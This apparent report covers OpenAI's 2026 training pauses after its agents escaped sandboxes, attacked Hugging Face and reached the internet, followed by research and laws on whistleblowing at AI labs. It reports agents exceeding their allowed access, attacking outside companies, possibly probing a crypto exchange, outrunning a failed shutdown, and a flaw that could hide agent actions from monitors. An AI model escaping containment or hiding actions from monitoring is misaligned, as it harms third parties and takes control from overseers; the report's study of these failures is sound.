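Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning applied to the latest models OpenAI intended to release. It began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

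The slowdown was public by 10 August, when Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first time a frontier lab had openly slowed a model over hacking risks. OpenAI gave the details on 18 August and said it planned to rewrite its safety framework. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model that might have Critical hacking ability.

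OpenAI says it used the time to move risky work into stronger sandboxes, cut more of that work off from the internet and expand its monitoring. The company had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but now required it for all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models used tools. This monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI calculated that it would have paged the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

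Paging staff earlier might not have been enough, though. Responders had received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule for serious alerts might have made more difference, because on 27 June staff would have had to prove the alert was false to continue the test.

The monitoring relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the text the model produces while working through a task. Fortune noted research showing that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew about this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

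### The September escape

On 20 September an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task got out of its restricted environment and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the escape five days later, together with a new pause in training. Kahn took the escape as a sign that the summer's security improvements had not been enough.

OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes, but an agent still got out about a month after the company announced the improvements. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported on 1 September that some researchers thought better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

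Detection had improved greatly, however. In July agents had internet access for 11 days before OpenAI noticed, while in September its monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported the failure. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner.

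The known harm was also far smaller than in July, when hundreds of agents had attacked a company. This time, one agent had sent queries to a chatbot. But OpenAI may not have caught everything. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

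The summer pause gave OpenAI much faster warning, but not a secure sandbox or a dependable way to stop a run.

### The terms for restarting

Both pauses had restart conditions of some kind, but the ones OpenAI announced in September were more specific.

| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and some other research | Training and other use of the most capable models in research |
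| What had to happen first | Better sandboxes and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence that models behave as intended | Proof that OpenAI had closed the gap, plus further red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses) |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | At most 11 days |

The September conditions were better because they included a test that OpenAI could fail. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new sandboxes, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI reported on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that the flaws included new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks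 that were supposed to be isolated. But OpenAI had also red-teamed its systems during the summer pause, and the September agent still found a gap, so the value of a promise to test further depends on how good the testing is.

OpenAI also decided for itself whether it had met its conditions, whereas on a Norwegian oil platform an outside regulator decides whether work can resume after a safety representative has stopped it. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had reported finding several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

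OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. On 18 November it set out its approach to sandboxing, monitoring and incident response in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI is still reviewing past agent activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

It isn't clear whether the restart included the largest planned run. OpenAI had said in August that before going ahead with that run, it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended. Closing a gap in a sandbox doesn't provide that evidence, because at best it shows that a model that tries to get out will fail.

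### Other halts at the labs

OpenAI also paused access to an internal model built for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI then used these failures to design new tests. It published this account on 20 July, the same day its staff linked the company's agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

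This is a better example of insiders acting on what they had seen, since OpenAI mentions no outside complaint or public incident as the trigger. The halt was also small, because few people can have been relying on a model in limited internal use.

Anthropic's pause of several weeks, by contrast, followed public incidents. The company also adopted a stricter system for stopping its models. According to Nolan, it automatically blocks any action that looks like an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a human, whereas OpenAI's staff get 30 minutes to investigate. Automatic blocking will probably interrupt more harmless work, but it doesn't depend on a tired responder making the right decision. Anthropic had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before it reported its incidents, so it had seen some need for better security but hadn't done enough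 to prevent the incidents.

### Were the pauses responsible or just late?

Some observers gave OpenAI credit for the summer pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered it a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A halt ordered by management has a big practical advantage, because the people who can restart the work are the ones who chose to stop it. OpenAI also reported great cost and delays to its research, and it kept its largest run on hold after the two weeks were over. The September pause is stronger evidence of good faith, since OpenAI stopped again after an escape that had done little known harm.

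Others welcomed the pauses but wanted more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, said, "Next time let's do it proactively". OpenAI was also under political pressure by then. In early August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawmakers in both parties were calling for new scrutiny and regulation, so continuing as normal would also have carried risks.

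The critics are right that OpenAI limited its pauses to what its business could bear. Both were short, and smaller-scale training continued during the summer. OpenAI was also open about its priorities, writing in *Pacing our model development* that "the point is not to stop progress".

But commercial pressure is a poor explanation for why the first pause came so late. On 27 June staff could have stopped a single test, largely of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. This would have caused little disruption and probably delayed no product. The responders who looked into the alert didn't think it was serious enough, and the leaders who might have disagreed didn't know about the message board. A halt that depends on management can't begin until management learns of the problem, which here took nearly two months and an attack on another company.

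## Whistleblowing: what research across industries shows

Researchers outside AI have spent decades studying how staff report wrongdoing and how organisations respond, mostly in cases of fraud.

### What makes a report effective

In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Near and Miceli complained that US states were passing laws to protect whistleblowers even though almost nobody had studied what makes a report effective. They called whistleblowing effective to the extent that the questionable practice stops within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the report.

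The words "at least partly because" are hard to apply in practice. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the fraud. They count only whoever set a scandal in motion, not people who added details later.

Near and Miceli expect a whistleblower's success to depend largely on four things. The whistleblower needs credibility, because the recipient usually can't check everything in a report. The whistleblower's own power also helps, but a powerful recipient helps only by taking the whistleblower's side. Convincing evidence makes a report harder to dismiss. An organisation that depends on a practice for its income or survival will fight to keep it, so an engineer with good evidence about a minor product may succeed where an executive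 with equally good evidence about the main product fails.

*Whistleblowing in financial practice* (Al-Thani and Wright, 2026) describes whistleblowing as a struggle for influence. In this view, the whistleblower tries to persuade the "dominant coalition", the people who really run the organisation, to act against some of its members. If the coalition retaliates, it does so to restore its preferred balance of power.

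### What the large studies measured

The large studies of US companies use outcomes that are easier to count than whether a practice stopped.

Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and screened out smaller companies and weak claims. That left 216 alleged frauds at companies with at least $750 million in assets. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first brought it to light. Employees accounted for 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The true share for employees may be higher, since staff may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists credited with a discovery. Employees have a big advantage over outsiders because they come across fraud in their normal work.

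Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made through internal hotlines, mostly by employees, at more than 1,000 public companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about an earlier draft, they reported that companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

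The link between more complaints and fewer lawsuits counts against the common assumption that many complaints mean a company is in trouble. It doesn't prove that the complaints prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. Also, more than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety.

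*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared US enforcement actions over false financial reporting with and without a whistleblower. It drew partly on 934 complaints from employees who said their employers had punished them for speaking up. When a whistleblower took part, regulators began proceedings sooner, penalties were higher and guilty executives spent longer in prison. An earlier version, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), covered 1,133 actions going back to 1978, 145 of them with a whistleblower. After adjusting for the seriousness of the case, it estimated the difference at about $77 million in company penalties and 22 months in prison. These figures are only a rough guide because the final version covers a shorter period.

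Whistleblowers may still come forward in the worst cases, in ways the adjustments miss. The comparison also leaves out every report that regulators ignored. Harry Markopolos, an outsider who worked out that Bernie Madoff was running a huge investment fraud, warned the SEC five times over nine years without success.

### From the first complaint to the outside world

Most whistleblowers first report inside the organisation, and those who go outside usually do so only after several internal attempts fail. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied 868 cases from a British advice line. People typically tried two or three times internally before going outside, and each time they tended to look for someone more independent of the problem. Callers to an advice line have probably had more trouble than most whistleblowers, but the paper also cites an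 Australian study of public-sector workers, in which 97% of whistleblowing began internally and 90% never left the organisation.

The pattern is different in famous cases. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report outside their organization, and at least 83% made their last one outside it. The sample's bias towards famous cases probably explains much of the difference.

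Many people don't realise at first that they are blowing the whistle. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe interviews by Rothschild and Miethe with more than 200 US whistleblowers, many of whom had become whistleblowers "almost by accident". They told their line manager and then senior management, each time expecting someone to fix the problem. Management's attempt to discredit or punish them turned them into determined opponents, which suggests that retaliation can cause an external report as well as follow one.

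In 2020, nurses in Quebec emailed superiors or filed incident reports about dangers at work, according to *Blowing the whistle during the first wave of COVID‐19*. This achieved little, and some nurses were reprimanded or suspended for it. One nurse who wanted to report a lack of protective equipment asked everyone what the official channel was, and nobody knew. Many nurses then turned to outside channels.

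Reporting wrongdoing outside the organisation seems to work better than reporting it internally. Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarise a study by Dworkin and Baucus of 33 legal cases in which employers had fired whistleblowers. Internal reports usually failed to stop the wrongdoing, partly because most people complained directly to managers who were involved in it. External reports more often led to investigations and remedial action. A regulator or journalist doesn't need those managers' approval to act and can put pressure on them that they can't ignore.

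Reporting outside the organization makes reprisals more likely. Managers who lose control of a complaint face public embarrassment or legal penalties, so they have more reason to discredit the whistleblower, and colleagues may see an external report as disloyal. Dworkin and Baucus found that external whistleblowers suffered more extensive retaliation, but that employers tended to fire internal whistleblowers immediately and external ones later.

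Some of the apparent advantage of going outside is probably due to the stronger evidence that external whistleblowers in that study had. Someone who takes a weak case to a regulator may face reprisal without bringing about change.

### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

Published retaliation rates range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths, mainly because researchers start with different groups of people. The lowest figure, from a 2011 survey of US workers that the CFA Institute summarised, covers everyone who reported any wrongdoing, including people whose managers simply dealt with the problem. At the other extreme, a researcher interviewed in India Environment Portal's *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* found 394 whistleblowers through a contact who had taken nearly 1,000 calls. People who make such calls are likely to be in serious disputes already.

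| Sample | What counted as retaliation | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| US workers who reported wrongdoing, 2011 survey | Anything the worker considered retaliation | 22% |
| Beri and Baker's 30 well-known cases | Any retaliation, from harassment to death threats | 57–67% |
| 394 whistleblowers, India Environment Portal interview | Losing the job | 69% of internal and about 84% of external whistleblowers |
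| Employees named in Dyck and colleagues' fraud cases | Dismissal, resignation under pressure or significantly changed duties | 82% |

The often-quoted 82% figure rests on very few cases. Dyck and colleagues studied 27 employee whistleblowers, and 37% of them concealed their identity, which leaves about 17. The figure also relies on the employees' own allegations. Some had sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these employees had lost their jobs for reporting or had reported in revenge for losing them.

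*What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and found that 31 took only the whistleblower's perspective, so the evidence is largely one-sided. Twenty-six of the studies included people from the United States, so the rates reported in this research may not hold elsewhere.

*Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases* (Schweller, 2024) shows that people who report internally can still face retaliation. The figure in its title doesn't establish that internal reporting is more dangerous than external reporting. If nearly all reports begin internally, as they did in Australia, most retaliation cases will come from internal reports even when each one carries a lower risk. Treatment also varied with rank in the British cases. According to Board Agenda, executives received more support, while unskilled workers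 suffered the most retaliation short of dismissal.

The survey's figure of about one in five is probably the best estimate of the risk of retaliation for an ordinary complaint. Someone who persists against determined managers is more likely than not to face retaliation.

### Do rewards bring better reports?

Under a US law on fraud against the federal government, a whistleblower can sue and collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such suits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of frauds in other industries. Three whistleblowers in their sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In contrast, Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, offered what he knew to a short seller, lawyers, a newspaper and the government, and got only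 a small consulting contract.

Healthcare workers might also report more because they feel a stronger moral duty, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for other features of the industry. This is good evidence that money motivates people to report.

There is less evidence about whether paying whistleblowers also attracts weak reports. Dyck and colleagues found a lower share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than elsewhere. But they counted shareholder lawsuits, which law firms file when share prices fall, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of employees' tips. The SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. A tip can be useful without earning a reward, because the SEC pays only when a case ends in penalties of more than $1 million,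 but its staff still had to sort through all the tips.

Beri and Baker favour rewarding whistleblowers and argue that false tips do little harm as long as the regulator rarely acts on them. That is reasonable for a regulator with enough staff, but critics they cite say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people for this work.

A different objection is that rewards could make companies more secretive. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager who finds a defect must decide whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to the authorities. Moderate rewards encourage reporting, but very large ones reduce it, because the manager expects the worker to report the defect and so keeps it secret. Zheng points to Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder restricted information so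 tightly that employees struggled to see how faulty its devices were. But Theranos had plenty of other reasons for secrecy, and the model hasn't been tested on real companies.

Limited evidence suggests that rewards change where people report. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of internal reports after a 2010 law introduced the SEC's whistleblower rewards. Some employees may have gone straight to the SEC, although the share would also have fallen if other kinds of complaint had grown faster.

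### Does anonymity cost credibility?

Anonymity protects whistleblowers because a manager can't punish someone without knowing who it is. *What Makes You a Whistleblower?*, a study across several countries, found that people generally prefer anonymous channels for reporting serious wrongdoing. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, but the sample draws on famous cases, which are more likely to involve people whose names are known. Two of the four who sought anonymity later lost it.

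The recipient of an anonymous report can't judge what the reporter was in a position to see, and may have no way to ask questions. Stubben and Welch note that some managers also fear poor performers will file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection before they lose their jobs. In their study, companies with busier hotlines had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that most hotline reports aren't worthless. But those hotlines took both anonymous and named reports, so the results don't show how much anonymity reduces a report's credibility.

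How much anonymity weakens a report probably depends on the evidence. A leaked invoice can be persuasive whoever sends it, but an expert's opinion that a system is unsafe is much less persuasive without the expert's name. Anonymity also offers little protection when only a few people know the facts. Beri and Baker suggest letting people report through a lawyer, which keeps their names from the employer while giving investigators someone to question. They also point out that going public can offer some protection because it makes retaliation easier to see.

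### Dangers that are legal and have not yet caused harm

Fraud is a poor model for some of the dangers that worry AI researchers, because it is illegal and usually leaves records that an outsider can check. A warning that a new system might cause a disaster is a prediction, and competent colleagues may honestly disagree with it.

Still, whistleblowing research covers safety as well as fraud. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* notes that whistleblowing laws cover both risks to patient safety and breaches of the law. Safety violations made up 20% of Beri and Baker's cases and fraud 23%, though a violation still implies that someone had broken a rule. The Quebec nurses were warning about a danger, and they met the same inaction and punishment as people who report fraud. People who raise concerns about AI will therefore probably also usually go to a manager before an outsider,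 and risk reprisal along the way.

The benefits of reporting externally are less likely to carry over to AI labs. A regulator can force a company to stop a fraud because fraud is illegal, but it may have no power over a risky project that breaks no rule. The whistleblower could then face the reprisals that come with an external report and gain little beyond publicity. Rewards paid as a share of a fine also don't work if there is no fine.

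Internal reporting has an advantage here because managers can stop a lawful project without proof that anyone has broken the law. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* considers an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, but whose research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire them for speaking up. It proposes that the engineer go to an audit team that is independent of management and reports to the board. This would keep sensitive technical details private, but it would work only if the board was willing and able to overrule management.

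## Whistleblowing at AI labs and the laws that protect it

Most US whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, but AI insiders who raise an alarm can rarely point to a broken law. This left the first OpenAI whistleblowers with little protection in 2024. California has since protected some warnings about dangerous but lawful work, provided they go to a recipient the law specifies. That condition matters because two of the main disputes at OpenAI concern staff who talked to outside safety researchers.

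### The cases of 2024

The first case was about the exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and confirmed his refusal online in May. Refusing put at risk equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts how the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI and could not mention that the agreement existed.

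OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day Altman said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI soon promised to drop the clause and release most former staff from it. More than 500 people may have signed it. Altman denied knowing about the threat to equity, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it.

Few whistleblowers get results this quickly. Piper had documents that anyone could read, and OpenAI could give up the clause without delaying a product. Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements. But both companies acted voluntarily, and US law still allowed another lab to write a similar contract.

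Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is much less clear. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, but could not establish what either had allegedly leaked. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety, said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this and later cited the memo as a major reason for firing him. According to Aschenbrenner, the alleged leak was a planning document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to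 his dismissal.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous reporting channels, support open criticism and not punish staff who share confidential information about risks. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

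Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders still had nothing to check.

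OpenAI responded by pointing to an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, both set up before the letter. AIWI credits the episode with influencing later laws, including California's SB 53. The episode probably helped, although an earlier California bill, SB 1047, already contained whistleblower protections.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements broke federal whistleblower law. A regulator could act on this more easily than on a warning about future AI, because the SEC has a rule against agreements that stop people from reporting to it. Five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint, but no SEC action has become public.

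### Warnings and firings in 2026

According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues don't claim to know the real reason, but they argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

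Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees also warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, described this exchange in a letter to Altman on 29 October, citing The New York Times. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

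If this account is right, commercial pressure did more damage than OpenAI's own timeline suggests. Even if the responders who let the ExploitGym test continue in June weren't thinking about launch dates, executives had already put speed ahead of the monitoring that might have shown the responders what was happening.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them, without giving details, of breaking clear policies on sensitive information and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

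The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR about the Hugging Face attack was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives the other two accounts. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could access because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.

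OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also for ordinary privacy, and the messages that could show which was the case here may no longer exist. Koch, who works for a group that supports AI whistleblowers, sides firmly with the researchers. OpenAI has published no evidence. The House Democrats asked it to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why that justified firing them.

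The case resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both cases, OpenAI alleged a leak, and the employees replied that they had been careful with sensitive material when discussing safety with outsiders. Whoever is right, the firings probably discouraged other staff from speaking up. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about them had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

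It is too early to know how many insiders have used SB 53. Starting in 2027, the state Attorney General must publish anonymised totals of their reports every year. In February 2026, an outside watchdog, not an employee, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the accusation and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

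In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and quotes a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet. If they are accurate, an insider could help most by telling investigators which records to demand.

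### What the laws cover

SB 53 protects two kinds of report. Any employee can report a violation of the law, a right that already existed in California's Labor Code. SB 53 expanded what employees can report under this right by giving labs new duties, such as following their published safety frameworks, reporting critical safety incidents and not making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. "Covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report certain dangers even if the lab has broken no law.

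The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a high threshold for danger, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large.

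An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but must first show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. If the employee's complaint qualified for protection, this rule would help the employee in cases like the January firing, where the two sides give different reasons. A judge can also issue a temporary order against the company that stays in force during an appeal. But the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules.

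The table compares California's rules with others as of December 2026. The federal bill is not yet law.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | How sure they must be | Who can receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: dangers | Covered employees | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause to believe | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with power to investigate | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
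| California: violations | All employees | Any violation of the law, including SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Similar |
| EU AI Act | Employees, contractors, directors, shareholders, former staff | Breaches of the Act | Reasonable grounds to believe | The company or authorities; the public in some cases | Compensation, temporary court orders |
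| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), proposed | Employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" | Reasonable belief | Regulators, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, contractors | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | Public bodies, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, penalties |
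| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Good-faith belief | Public bodies, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could report a failure to do this before any harm occurred. The directive also allows people to go public if the authorities don't act in time or the public faces imminent danger. LawAI notes that it protects family members too, which would be valuable around San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so staff in California probably can't depend on it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and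 Chen, 2026) is a guide for lab staff to the Californian and European rules.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would prevent companies from using confidentiality agreements to block protected reports, and would let whistleblowers go to court instead of private arbitration. AIWI summarises the bill as requiring whistleblowers to have a good-faith belief in what they report, although the bill's wording is closer to requiring a reasonable belief.

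New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that take effect in January 2027. Both states' general whistleblower laws already protect reports of some dangers, and employees could use them to report breaches of the new AI laws. New York's general law covers contractors and can apply when only one person is in danger. In both respects it is broader than California's SB 53, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls the strongest state law. An earlier version of SB 53 also covered contractors, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators removed them.

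Several early supporters of SB 53 regretted how much legislators had narrowed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The newspaper also described the law as protecting employees only when someone has already been hurt or a catastrophe threatens. That description omits the right to report violations, which is probably more useful. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the state could still make the law work well by interpreting it generously. Much depends on whether "covered employee" includes everyone who works on information security or only a small team.

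None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who takes a concern straight to a newspaper or an outside safety group. So Korbak, Balesni and Wang would have trouble claiming protection for their conversations with METR or Greenblatt, even if they had been warning about a catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't protect the outside evaluators either.

Safety researchers face a further difficulty because finding dangers is their job. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that an employer could argue that researchers who raised a concern were "merely doing their job" and so don't qualify as whistleblowers. It recommends that laws explicitly protect routine reports. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by covering staff who work on safety, but it doesn't mention routine reports.

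### Suspecting a false result without proof

A warning about a lawful danger usually has to meet two tests. The danger must be serious and concrete enough to count as "substantial and specific," and the whistleblower must have strong enough grounds for a "reasonable belief" that it exists. A report of a violation needs only a reasonable belief that someone broke the law.

Suppose a safety researcher in California is checking a new model's published safety report. According to the report, the model completed four of 40 tasks in a bioweapons test, but the raw logs record 12. The testing team may have excluded the other eight because those tasks were faulty. The researcher asks for an explanation but doesn't get one, and has no access to the team's analysis.

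To report a danger under SB 53, the researcher would need to be a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The logs alone don't provide that cause, because completing 12 tasks may not help anyone kill more than 50 people, and the act excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form.

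Reporting a violation is much easier. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the researcher only needs reasonable cause to believe that the published figure is such a statement. The mismatch and the unanswered question are probably enough, although a court might disagree. The lab could defend itself by showing that it acted reasonably and in good faith when it published the figure. But the law would still protect the researcher if the excluded tasks turned out to be faulty, because the mistake would have been reasonable.

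If the researcher hasn't seen the logs and is suspicious only because a colleague seemed evasive, they could still use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires, provided they are a covered employee at a large lab. Using the channel requires only good faith. The lab must give the employee monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. But LawAI found that if the lab discovers who sent the report and punishes them, SB 53 gives them no claim unless they also had reasonable cause. Employees with the weakest evidence therefore have the least protection, even though they most need someone else to check it. Illinois's good-faith test is more favorable to these employees.

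If the false result appeared only in an internal memo, the researcher would have a harder time showing a violation. The researcher could argue that the lab had broken its own safety framework, if the framework requires accurate test results before a release.

So the researcher does best to report the false statement and let others judge how large the danger is. But the state might then address only the statement, and even the maximum penalty for it may not persuade a lab to withdraw a profitable model.

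### What the labs promise their staff

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI found several weaknesses: the ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding, the company's lawyers might be able to keep an investigation's findings secret, and it is unclear how independent the process is from executives and the legal and human resources departments.

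The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores AI companies in its AI Safety Index. According to the January 2026 edition, OpenAI was the only major lab that had published its full whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. The institute also scores companies on whether their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements leave staff free to report safety problems.

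| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
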